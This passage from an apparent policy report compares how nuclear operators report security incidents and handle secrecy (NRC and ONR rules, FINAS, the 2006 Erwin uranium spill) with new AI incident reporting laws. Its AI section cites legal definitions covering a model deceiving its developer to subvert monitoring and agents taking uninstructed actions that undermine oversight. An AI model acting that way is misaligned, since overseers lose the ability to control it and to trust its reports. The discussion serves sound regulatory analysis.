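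In the earlier example of the dead motion sensor, a guard covered the lobby in time. If nobody had been free until the afternoon, the plant would have had eight hours to call, and it would have been safest to count them from the test at 06.10. The deadline can change as staff learn more. If the investigator realised that the sensor's blind spot could defeat the plan for protecting the store, the plant would have four hours from that discovery to call, even with a guard in the lobby.

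Some incidents also need a report under the safety rules. The site can make all the required reports in one call if it names each regulation it is reporting under, which avoids giving the NRC conflicting accounts. These requirements may change, because the NRC's proposed rule of June 2026 also covers event notifications.

### What can go over an ordinary telephone

A caller who must report within 15 minutes may not have time to find a secure telephone. The rules allow for this, but they are more lenient about Safeguards Information than about classified information.

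When a site makes one of these calls, an exception for emergencies and extraordinary conditions lets it give Safeguards Information over an ordinary line. The NRC suggests using secure equipment if it is readily available and wouldn't delay the call. This seems the right balance, because a delay could leave other sites without a warning, while an eavesdropper would have to be listening at that moment.

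To report classified information, the caller rings the ordinary number and asks for a transfer to a secure telephone. If the secure equipment isn't working, perhaps because of the attack, the caller must still meet the deadline, leave out the classified details, and tell the NRC that the secure line is down. If the event is serious enough, the NRC's emergency managers can direct the caller to give classified national security information over the open line, and the site must document this in its written report. They can't give that direction for Restricted Data, a separate legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons.

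Few people can compose a careful unclassified summary while guards are chasing an intruder, so a site could write short scripts in advance for the most likely calls, with blanks for the time and status, and keep them beside the telephone. "Intruder inside the protected area, guards responding" is enough to start with, and the caller doesn't have to decide under pressure whether the building's name is classified.

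### A written report for a stranger

The site has 60 days from the call to send a written report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Written follow-up reports of physical security events* requires a short abstract and a narrative. The narrative must be clear to a reader who has a general understanding of security programmes but doesn't know the site. It covers much the same items as the site's own record. Some calls, such as those that only concern contact with the police, don't need a written report.

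A report written for outsiders needs more detail, which makes it both more useful and more sensitive. A guard can write "lobby sensor dead again" and his colleagues will understand. In a report to the NRC, the plant would have to explain where the sensor is, what it protects, and why staff at the alarm station couldn't tell that it had no power. Those details would also help an intruder get past the sensor.

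If the report contains Safeguards Information or classified information, the site must protect the whole report accordingly, but the rule doesn't require it to leave any of these details out. The site must send a classified report to a special postal address or by the NRC's secure email. Keeping the details in is right for a report to a regulator, who can't judge whether a repair is adequate without knowing what was wrong.

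The delay also reduces the risk a little. If the plant had called the NRC on Tuesday 14 April, its report would have been due by 13 June, two weeks after the planned date for the new wiring. If the electricians had finished on time, a thief who stole the report would read about a weakness that no longer existed.

### Why speed and completeness conflict

Making two reports lets a site first give the regulator the information needed to act, and explain the causes later. First accounts of incidents are often wrong. For example, a container reported missing may be on another shelf, and a suspected intruder may be a contractor with an expired badge. But a regulator who waited for a reliable account would receive it too late to warn anyone. Demanding every detail in the first call would keep people on the telephone when they should be dealing with the incident, and would put sensitive facts on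 an open line before anyone had considered whether to protect them.

This works only if sites can easily correct the first report. Under the American rules, a site that learns significant new information must telephone again. The NRC recommends calling within the same time limit as the original call, counted from when staff decide the new information is significant. It gives the example of a bomb search that finds nothing, which is worth reporting because other people may be acting on the first call.

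A site can also retract a notification by phoning with its reasons. In one of the NRC's examples, a site retracts its notification on day 35 and doesn't have to send a written report. In another, the site sends its report on day 59 and retracts the notification on day 85, so it has to send a revised report to complete the NRC's records. If a site wants to retract because nobody meant any harm, it can rely on the conclusions of the police or an intelligence agency. The NRC doesn't expect sites to have the resources to assess intent themselves. Relying on outside conclusions is a useful safeguard, because a site would usually prefer an innocent explanation.

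Filing two reports still leaves a timing problem, because another site may have the same sensor and 60 days is a long time for it to wait. The American list of contents for the written report also omits lessons for other operators, which the British list includes.

### The British sequence

British regulations require operators to report security incidents as soon as practicable, and at the latest within 24 hours of learning of them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks operators to telephone the security inspector first and then send the details in writing. The same deadline applies to a bomb and a storm-damaged fence, so staff don't have to rank an incident before they call. The drawback is that an inspector may get several calls about minor incidents. ONR can reduce the number by approving an operator's own process for minor breaches of its security plan and other minor matters,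 which may then not need reporting.

The official documents differ on when the 24 hours begin. Under the regulations, they begin when the operator learns of the event, but under the ONR procedure, they begin when the operator confirms its category. Suppose an operator learns of a damaged fence at 5 p.m. on Friday, and a manager categorises the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday. Under the procedure, the manager appears to have until Tuesday morning, but operators should follow the regulations, under which the deadline passed on Saturday afternoon.

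The written notification covers much more than an American site has to report in its first call about an attack. It includes the time and place, the actual and possible consequences, the operator's view of how significant the incident is, and everyone else the operator has told. It also includes possible effects on other operators, so the inspector can warn them early.

The target for submitting the follow-up report is 60 calendar days after the notification. If the investigation is still going on, the operator can agree with the inspector to send an interim report that lists the outstanding work and gives a date for the final one. In the final report, the operator should include any lessons for other operators and explain how it has shared them or plans to. This is a good requirement because the person who has just finished the investigation is best placed to identify who else could have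 the same problem.

However, inspectors can waive this report for some categories of incident, including the category that covers failed cameras and detectors. Other sites could probably use the lessons from these failures more easily than the lessons from an attempted break-in. An inspector who waives the report could still ask for a sentence or two about who else might have the same equipment.

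ONR passes incident details to the government's energy department under an agreement on what ministers should hear about. The media-attention category comes from the same arrangements and gives ONR time to prepare for questions. An account that an operator wrote for a security inspector may therefore end up in a minister's briefing. The minister needs to know whether anyone is in danger and who is dealing with the incident, but not which camera failed. Operators can help by starting each notification with a short summary that officials can safely copy because it contains no protected details.

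### Sharing through FINAS

Regulators can require operators to report to them, but sharing between countries is mostly voluntary. For nuclear fuel plants, the main channel is the Fuel Incident Notification and Analysis System (FINAS), which the IAEA runs jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. FINAS covers plants from uranium mills to reprocessing works. Countries choose whether to report and which events to submit.

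Member countries submit few reports. In a 2020 review, the IAEA counted 289 events reported to a system that began in 1992, or around ten a year from 36 countries. The system had 40 member countries by June 2024, according to the IAEA's guidelines (2024).

Each country in FINAS appoints a national coordinator, who submits its reports. IAEA staff generally review a report within 30 days and may ask the coordinator to clarify it. They then publish it on a secure website and notify every user. Like the two national regulators, FINAS accepts incomplete early reports. For a serious event, the coordinator can send a preliminary report as soon as possible, so that other countries can respond, and a main report once the findings are final. A follow-up report can add anything investigators learn later.

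FINAS coordinators can read all the reports and can arrange read-only access for regulators, operators, equipment suppliers and researchers in their own countries. Users who want to show a report to an outsider need permission from their coordinator if the report is from their own country, and from the IAEA if it is not. The IAEA argued in its 2020 review that restricting access encourages countries to disclose details. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no open version of FINAS to compare it with.

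Access to reports is restricted, and the IAEA guidelines also say that reports must not contain any technical detail or diagram that may disclose security or non-proliferation features. Security events can still be reported, and FINAS has a code for security, safeguards, sabotage and tampering. A coordinator could report that someone had tampered with a valve, what this did to the process and how staff recovered, but would have to leave out how the person got past a locked door. This limit seems sensible because the reports have readers in dozens of countries.

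Some of the advice on clear writing also helps with security. The guidelines recommend descriptive names for equipment instead of a site's internal codes, which foreign readers wouldn't understand. An insider can find the exact item from such a code, but not from a description like "a valve on the acid line". Countries can also submit a "generic" report that draws common lessons from several events, which also makes it harder to connect a weakness with a particular plant.

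### What readers lose

Readers often lose very little when a report omits the site's name. The 2020 review describes an event in which engineers had calculated that a crane would stay up in an earthquake because restraints would hold it. When staff went to inspect the restraints, they found that nobody had ever installed them. Any operator with a crane can use that lesson without knowing where the event happened, although an operator that had hired the same installer would want more detail.

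Other omissions matter more, such as one in the guidelines' example of a broken pipe that leaked plutonium nitrate into a containment cell at a reprocessing plant. The operator improved its leak detection afterwards, but the example omits how long the leak had gone unnoticed. Because the leak at THORP went unnoticed for eight months, other operators would probably want to know this detail first, to help them judge whether their own checks were frequent enough.

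The guidelines also describe an accident at a uranium conversion plant, where workers used a steel bucket to pour seven batches of solution into a tank meant for one. The tank then held 16.6 kg of uranium, against a limit of 2.4 kg, and a chain reaction began. The guidelines don't name the plant, but anyone in the industry will recognise the 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, so leaving out the name protected nobody. Most of the lesson depends on the details about the bucket and the quantities, which the guidelines include.

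The IAEA also warns against using FINAS for statistical studies, because it contains only events that countries thought important enough to share. The 2020 review nevertheless classes 38% of reported causes as human factors and 25% as design, modification and quality assurance. These percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. They can't show how often security and safety failures have the same causes, because few purely security failures are likely to reach FINAS.

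### Events that FINAS leaves out

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which is separate from FINAS, covers nuclear and other radioactive material that is outside official control, for example because someone has lost, stolen or tried to sell it. FINAS doesn't cover fuel that goes missing on the road and isn't designed for tracing stolen material. Governments report to the database voluntarily through appointed contacts, who can see the details. The public mostly sees totals and trends. The database helps governments notice patterns in theft and smuggling, but plant managers wouldn't use it for advice on maintaining alarms.

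The dead motion sensor fits neither system well. No material went missing, so it doesn't belong in the trafficking database. A FINAS report could include the lesson that batteries were missing from the maintenance schedule, but not that this model of sensor appears normal at the alarm station when it has no power. Operators of a foreign plant with the same sensors might replace all the batteries and still not know about the blind spot.

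European aviation law offers one way to pass on this kind of warning. Regulation 376/2014 requires airlines, airports and other organisations to report safety occurrences, generally within 72 hours. National authorities add the reports to a shared European database, without the names of the people involved. Newer rules on information security, known as Part-IS, build on this system. If an organisation finds an information-security incident or vulnerability that could be a significant risk to aviation safety, it must notify its authority at once, send a report within 72 hours and later explain what it has done in response. If the problem affects an aircraft or component, the organisation must also tell the company responsible for the design.

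That company can correct the product and alert every customer without saying who discovered the fault, but the customers learn less about what happened. Suppose an attacker reached an airline's software through a laptop that a mechanic had left connected overnight. Other airlines would receive a software update but might never hear about the laptop, and their own mechanics may have the same habit. Reporting through the designer therefore works better for faults in equipment than for faults in how people use it.

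The sensor's blind spot is an equipment fault, so the fuel plant could report it to the manufacturer once its security staff had confirmed that the sensor's behaviour alone was not protected information. The report wouldn't have to mention the lobby, the flat battery or the nine hours. The manufacturer could confirm the fault by unplugging a sensor in its own workshop.

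## Publishing what can be published and checking for misuse of secrecy

Total secrecy about an incident is sometimes justified, but it wasn't after the 2006 uranium spill at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. The NRC was withholding nearly everything about that plant and one other to protect the Navy's secrets, so the plant's neighbours didn't hear of a serious safety accident for fourteen months. When the NRC finally reviewed the documents, some needed no deletions.

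### Why the NRC withheld almost everything

Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin and BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, make fuel for the Navy's reactors from highly enriched uranium. In 2004 the Department of Energy's Office of Naval Reactors looked through the NRC's public website and found what it considered protected information about the Erwin plant's work for the Navy. On 10 May it told the NRC to treat documents about both companies as at least "official use only", a marking for unclassified information.

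The NRC made this a policy in August. It removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive, according to CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an Associated Press story. It also put the same marking on the policy itself, so outsiders couldn't read it either.

*Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information From the Public* (Pierson, 2005) explained the Navy's reasons to NRC staff, and they were serious. Naval Reactors worried about what an attacker could learn by combining the documents. The White House had asked agencies in 2002 to protect information related to homeland security, and both plants held uranium that a thief could use in a bomb. A blanket rule is also practical, because staff who judge documents one at a time will sometimes release one by mistake, and nobody can recall a document from the internet.

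However, the plan had no end date and described no specific harm. Pierson supplied staff with answers to questions the public might ask. If asked why the information was sensitive, staff were to reply that the NRC had determined it to be sensitive. If asked when it would become public again, they were to say that there were no plans to restore it. They were also to suggest that people who already had copies destroy them.

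### The spill and the hearing notice

The Erwin plant also dilutes weapons-grade uranium for use in commercial reactors, and the spill happened in that part of its operations. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution ran through a transfer line into a filter enclosure that nobody had approved for use. The solution drained onto the floor, and a supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

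Such a solution is fairly safe in a thin layer because neutrons escape before they can split many atoms, but the same amount in a deeper pool may start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill someone nearby. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 12, 2008* (2008) contains the company's notifications. The day after the spill, the company put the volume at 37 litres and rated the safety significance "very low", because the drains had worked and the liquid had stayed shallow. Six days later it reported that a disused equipment elevator had a pit 8 to 10 inches below the floor, and that no solution had collected there but no formal controls existed to keep a leak out.

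The NRC considered the spill more serious. It concluded that solution could have collected in the enclosure or the elevator shaft and started a chain reaction, in which case at least one worker would probably have become seriously ill or died. An ordinary internal report might have prevented the spill. The NRC found that staff had seen yellow solution in the enclosure before and had not told plant management, although the plant's procedures required them to.

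Secrecy did not stop the NRC from acting. Within two weeks it got the company to agree to keep the affected facility shut. The NRC's *Processing of Special Nuclear Material Currently in the BLEU Preparation Facility Systems* (2006) records that in July it let the company process some of the uranium held up in the equipment, so that staff could begin an overdue stocktake. The closure lasted seven months. After mediation, the NRC issued an order on 21 February 2007 that required an outside assessment of the company's safety culture but imposed no fine. A spokesman defended the lack of a fine, saying that lasting improvements were better than a fine each time something went wrong.

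Anyone adversely affected by the order had 20 days to request a hearing. But the NRC had marked the order "official use only", including the notice of that right, and the deadline passed on 13 March. No member of the public asked for a hearing, because none could find out about the order, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which summarises a New York Times article. Democrats on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce counted 45 licence amendments with the same marking, and argued that the policy had deprived the public of its legal right to a hearing.

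### How the accident became public

The NRC reports to Congress each year on the most significant events at the sites it licenses. The spill was one of only three such events for 2006. Under the policy, the report would not have named the plant, but the commissioners held a special vote to name it. One of them, Gregory Jaczko, had also named the company in a memo that became public. The press reported the story in May 2007.

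At a closed meeting on 30 May, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan distinguished information that could help a terrorist from information about an event that could have killed a worker. The NRC's head of operations, Luis Reyes, agreed that the agency had perhaps become too secretive. On 22 June the commissioners told staff to reconsider the criteria for withholding information, and in July the NRC (2007) released the first documents, including the order. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, gave the public a new 20-day period to request a hearing. Six requests arrived, by which time the order had been in force for five months.

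The NRC (2007) overturned the policy on 31 August. About 1,900 documents were unavailable to the public at the time, and staff were to review and release the important ones by May 2008, with sensitive passages removed.

Accounts differ on who prompted the policy change. In Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nuclear agency to release thousands of secret documents* (2007), an NRC spokesman attributes the review to questions from staff and commissioners, while OMB Watch's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* attributes the reversal to demands from Congress. The commissioners ordered the review eleven days before two senior House members wrote to complain, which supports the spokesman, but newspapers had already been asking questions for weeks. In either case, the policy stayed in place until an accident withheld under it became public.

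### What the NRC had to remove

In May 2008 the NRC released dozens of previously withheld event reports from the two plants. One concerns an evacuation alarm at Erwin that was meant to sound if a chain reaction began. On 31 May 2006 staff found that it could not sound across the whole of one complex, and that the fault might date from 1 May. The control panel had shown no sign of trouble. Lightning had damaged electronics around the plant on 20 May, so the maintenance manager recommended testing the alarm.

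The NRC deleted text from this report in seven places, each just before the word "Complex", evidently to remove the complex's name. It left in the probable fault (a short circuit in a card in the central panel), the dates, the lightning and how staff discovered the problem. Another plant with the same panel would need all of these details, but not the name.

The criteria for restricting details lead to much the same result. A broken evacuation alarm endangers workers but doesn't help anyone steal uranium, and after two years the fault had presumably long been repaired. There was some case for removing the name, because it gives a location. But the deletion may not have achieved much, because the NRC left in the name of a building at the complex, and someone who knew the site could probably work out the rest from that.

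The NRC released the report of the spill itself without deletions, along with a January 2004 report about a package of radioactive caesium that BWX Technologies had received from Baker Hughes, an oil-services company. The package gave off more radiation than the rules allowed. Neither report seems to have had anything to do with the Navy's secrets.

Redaction can also remove too much. The NRC's *Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc.; Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order* (2007) contains the full text of the February order. The agency decided it could release the text because it identified no current security issues. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* is a redacted copy of the same order. The table compares some details in the two versions.

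| Detail in the full order | In the redacted copy | Judged by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Staff had earlier seen yellow solution in the enclosure | The colour and the enclosure's number are missing | Open, because the colour helps workers recognise a leak |
| Solution could collect in the elevator pit | The pit is missing | Open, because other plants may have similar pits |
| The plant fell short in an exercise with mock attackers on 8 March 2006 | The date and the exercise are missing | Restricted until corrected |
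| The plant failed to secure or attend nuclear material on four dates | The whole item is missing | Restricted until corrected |
| Two guards deliberately skipped a vehicle search in August 2005 | The whole item is missing | Open once supervisors have dealt with it, since the requirement to search vehicles is public |

The redacted copy leaves out the security failures, and there was at least an argument for that, but it also leaves out the pit, the most useful safety lesson in the original. Someone with safety expertise should therefore check the deletions.

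### Restricting a whole facility

The NRC's main mistake was to decide what to restrict by facility. The Navy had a good case for protecting some details, and the NRC responded by restricting nearly every document about the two plants. It then had no reason to check whether a particular page contained anything an adversary could use. The argument that harmless details can become sensitive when combined might have justified removing certain facts from certain reports, but nobody had to identify what a reader could learn from the documents together that no single document revealed.

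The policy's exceptions might have covered the spill. Pierson's list exempted information about the BLEU project to dilute weapons-grade uranium, and the spill happened in the BLEU preparation facility. Elsewhere in the plan, though, the exception seems to apply only to work outside the plant's most closely guarded area. An NRC spokesman later said that it may be hard to separate the plant's secret work for the Navy from its commercial work. That is a fair point, since the two share a site, but staff managed to separate them in 2008.

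The NRC adopted the policy a year and a half before the spill, so the policy can't have been designed to hide it. Nuclear Fuel Services said afterwards that it would push to publicise any similar event. Much of the harm seems to have come from people following a rule that was too broad, which is a reason to check the rules as well as the people who follow them.

### When a company wants to avoid a debate

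Bayer CropScience had mixed motives for secrecy. In August 2008 an explosion at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. The plant also stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and planned to present its early findings at a public meeting in March 2009.

The plant received barges, so it came under maritime security law. The company claimed that many of the documents it had given the board were "sensitive security information" under that law, and that the board could not disclose them. The board postponed its meeting while it worked out with the Coast Guard what it could say.

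In April 2009 the company's president, William Buckner, testified to a House subcommittee that the company had real security concerns, but he conceded that it had also wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate or stop making it. The board held its meeting two days later. In 2010 Congress amended the maritime law to forbid using this marking to conceal violations or prevent embarrassment, much as the executive order on classification already did.

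A reviewer should check whether a security reason covers everything the company wants to withhold, not just whether it is plausible. The company had a plausible reason here, because an attacker would want to know where a tank of poison gas stands and how well its walls would resist a blast. That reason might have covered the tank's exact position, but not the cause of an explosion in another part of the plant or the question of whether the town should live beside the chemical at all.

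### Publishing part of the story

Redacting a finished document is the most informative way to publish part of it, since readers see the original account with gaps, but it is slow. The NRC allowed about eight months to review the documents from the two plants and planned to release only some of them. A plant that writes an open part when it first records an incident has much less to do later.

When the details are too sensitive to publish, a regulator can still publish a general statement. The NRC says whether a security finding at a named reactor was Green or more serious, but not which of the three higher levels it reached. It has also said, without publishing the data, that every power plant stayed Green throughout 2024 on its measure of how reliably intrusion detectors work. Neighbours learn from this that the regulator is satisfied, but they can't check its judgment.

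The law requires the NRC to send Congress a pair of reports each year on its security inspections, one classified and one unclassified. The latest pair, for 2025, went to committee leaders in June 2026. The NRC had nothing classified to report, so the restricted version was an "official use only" enclosure with details of each finding, which the NRC asked the committees to show only to people with a need to know. The public version is the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The table compares its totals with those in the previous year's edition, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

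| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 180 | 162 |
| Findings | 123 | 64 |
| Findings above the lowest level | 2 | 2 |
| Exercises with mock attackers | 38 | 33 |
| Exercises in which the site's defence was ineffective | 0 | 2 |

Findings fell by 48%, while inspections fell by only 10%, partly because a government shutdown interrupted inspections. The NRC attributes much of the fall in findings to fewer problems with cyber security, access control and equipment, and to a shift towards inspections focused on the greatest risks. Since June 2025, inspectors have had to check only the minimum number of items. Plants may have become more secure, or inspectors may have checked less, and the public half doesn't contain enough to tell which. Someone with the restricted half could at least see whether the kinds of findings that declined were ones that lighter inspections would miss.

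The public half also reveals more about the fuel plants than about the reactors, because the programme has only two fuel plants, in Erwin and Lynchburg. Inspectors found three violations there in 2025, all in access control and all of the lowest severity. A reader therefore knows that at least one of two named plants had trouble controlling who got in. This seems an acceptable risk for minor violations months after the event, but a more serious violation would be harder to publish this way.

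### Checks an organisation can run

A plant can look for overmarking by sampling its restricted records. Every quarter, a cleared reviewer from outside the security unit could draw 30 at random, read each one without looking at the stated reason for restricting it, and list the details he would restrict. He would then compare his list with what the plant restricted. If a tenth of all restricted records should not have been restricted, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). A clean sample therefore makes widespread overmarking unlikely, though it doesn't prove that every marking is right.

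The NRC could have done this with its documents on the two plants. Nobody has published how many of the 1,900 needed no deletions, but if even a tenth needed none, a reviewer reading for an afternoon in 2005 would probably have found one. The reviewer should also sample open records. Otherwise he can only recommend more openness, and the security unit will reasonably stop listening to him.

Sampling takes time, but a computer can track the share of records with a restricted part and the age of each restriction. Each unit needs its own figures. Suppose the security unit restricts something in 40% of its reports one quarter and 90% the next. It may have had a run of attempted intrusions, or a new supervisor may be overcautious, and someone should find out which. The share of records with no usable open part matters more, because nobody without access to the restricted part can learn from those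 records. An average age can hide a few very old restrictions, so managers should also see a list of the ten oldest and of every restriction past its review date. The caesium report was unavailable to the public until it was more than four years old, and such a list would have brought it to somebody's attention.

Staff also need a way to challenge a marking. Pierson's plan gave NRC staff a contact for reporting public documents that ought to be secret, but none for reporting secret documents that ought to be public. Outsiders could file a freedom of information request, but that is of limited use to people who don't know that a document exists. In a plant, the open part should list a contact for questions about the rest. Someone other than the person who applied the marking should review the challenge, answer by a set deadline and give written reasons for any refusal. Managers shouldn't take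 a year without challenges as a sign that every marking was right, because staff may not know about the procedure or may not think it worth the trouble.

The form for restricting a record should also include a question about whether anyone has a right or duty that depends on reading it. The NRC would have had to answer yes for an order that contained a hearing notice. At a plant, these people might include a union safety representative, an injured worker's doctor or the fire brigade. The organisation then has to give them the information they need in some form, or at least decide openly not to.

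These checks all rely on people inside the organisation, who may share its blind spots or its interest in avoiding embarrassment. An outside reviewer with full access can test the checks, which is especially useful where a company chooses which of its own incidents to publish, as AI developers often do. The reviewer should choose which records to examine, since a security manager asked for examples will tend to offer favourable ones. The reviewer should also be free to say publicly, in general terms, that they disagree with a restriction, because otherwise the organisation can give them full access and still ignore their advice.

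Giving a reviewer full access is not enough to prevent misuse of secrecy if the reviewer also sets the secrecy policy. The NRC knew all about the spill and judged its danger correctly, but it was also enforcing its own secrecy rule. The accident became public because the NRC had to give Congress a yearly list of serious events, so the commissioners had to decide whether to name the plant. A company could set itself a similar deadline by promising its board or regulator an annual public list of its most serious incidents, with a short reason for each name or detail it leaves out.

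## What AI developers must report and what they have disclosed

AI developers have far fewer duties to report incidents than nuclear operators, and newer ones. At the start of December 2026, European and Californian rules were in force, and New York's were due to begin on 1 January 2027. The White House had also told developers to report incidents, but had announced no penalty for those that didn't. The public has mostly learned of incidents in ways other than these reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, lists the sources as independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI systems had broken into, and the developers themselves.

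| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California (SB 53) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour disclosure a suitable authority such as the police |
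| New York (RAISE Act) | The same as California | 72 hours, with a separate 24-hour notice for imminent danger | A new state AI office, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process not yet designed when the demand was made |

### The European rules

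Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, according to the legal website Mondaq. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Whether an event counts as serious depends on its consequences, which a developer may not know at first.

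Developers can sign a code of practice that adds the details. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, signatories must report details including the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrections. After the first report, they must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

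The sequence resembles the nuclear one, with a quick notice and a fuller account later. The reports could contain much of what a nuclear plant would put in the restricted part of a split record, and the AI Office will hold them for several competing companies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Article 78 of the Act, which deals with confidentiality, lets European authorities share information with other countries that have made confidentiality agreements with them.

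Other European laws put duties on the organisation that an AI system breaks into. If personal data is affected, that organisation normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. Operators of important services may have to give an early warning within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the victim becomes aware of the breach, so if only the developer knows about it, they don't start until the developer tells the victim.

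### What California requires and what it lets developers withhold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and with a copy of them a thief could run the model.)
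- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
- Developers lose control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

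If someone copied the weights of a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require the developer to file a report. This is an odd gap in a law about dangerous technology, since an American nuclear plant must report a theft within an hour, whether or not anyone was injured.

The report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers may amend it later but don't have to. A report this brief is unlikely to reveal a weakness, but officials can learn little from it.

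SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Few companies train models large enough to be covered, so if a total is small, readers may be able to guess which companies were involved.

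The law's redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish, such as safety frameworks and the reports issued with new models, but not to incident reports. A developer may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cyber security, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of and justification for each redaction in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must also keep the full text for five years.

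Requiring developers to state a reason for each redaction is a good rule, and close to what American officials must do when they classify information. But SB 53 also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, which may have nothing to do with security. It doesn't expressly forbid redactions meant to avoid embarrassment, although these would fail its necessity test. The law doesn't provide for routine checks of redactions. It relies on the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with revenue above $500 million.

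### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so it shortens the reporting deadline without covering more kinds of incidents. New York's 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California's 15 days begin on "discovering" the incident. New York's wording is better because a company can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate an incident it already has good reason to believe happened.

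Developers send reports through a secure portal to DIGIT, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer that warns the police of an imminent danger must still send DIGIT the ordinary report. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, although registration and some other duties apply only to large ones. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

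Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting how officials share companies' assessments of models that the companies use internally. Those assessments may contain the first signs of a danger to national security, and a state agency has little power to deal with such a danger.

### The White House demand

Before October 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. In September, the Singapore broadcaster CNA set out the laws that might still apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data is exposed. A model's alarming behaviour in a test might not trigger any of these laws.

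In a statement on 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) told developers to disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but it specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. It did warn that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

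A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for the reports. Until the process exists, developers have to work out for themselves whom to call, how much to say and how to protect what they send. Several bills in Congress would make reporting compulsory, but Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that they have yet to become law. The demand for reports therefore looks more like strong political pressure than an ordinary legal duty, though that pressure may be enough to persuade companies that want government contracts or goodwill.

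More detailed federal guidance followed on 16 October, but it is voluntary. The agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cyber security (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Both definitions cover far more than SB 53 does.

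According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks developers to meet any legal duty to report to CISA, to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. It also asks them to coordinate with affected parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has merit, because a hospital or a police force can't rely on a warning that the developer may choose not to give.

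Candid reports also carry a legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that an account of what failed and when engineers knew can help prevent another incident, but can also be used in a lawsuit over the one it describes. Unless the new process protects such reports, lawyers will tend to shorten them. GovAI proposes trialing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reporting.

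### Sharing among developers

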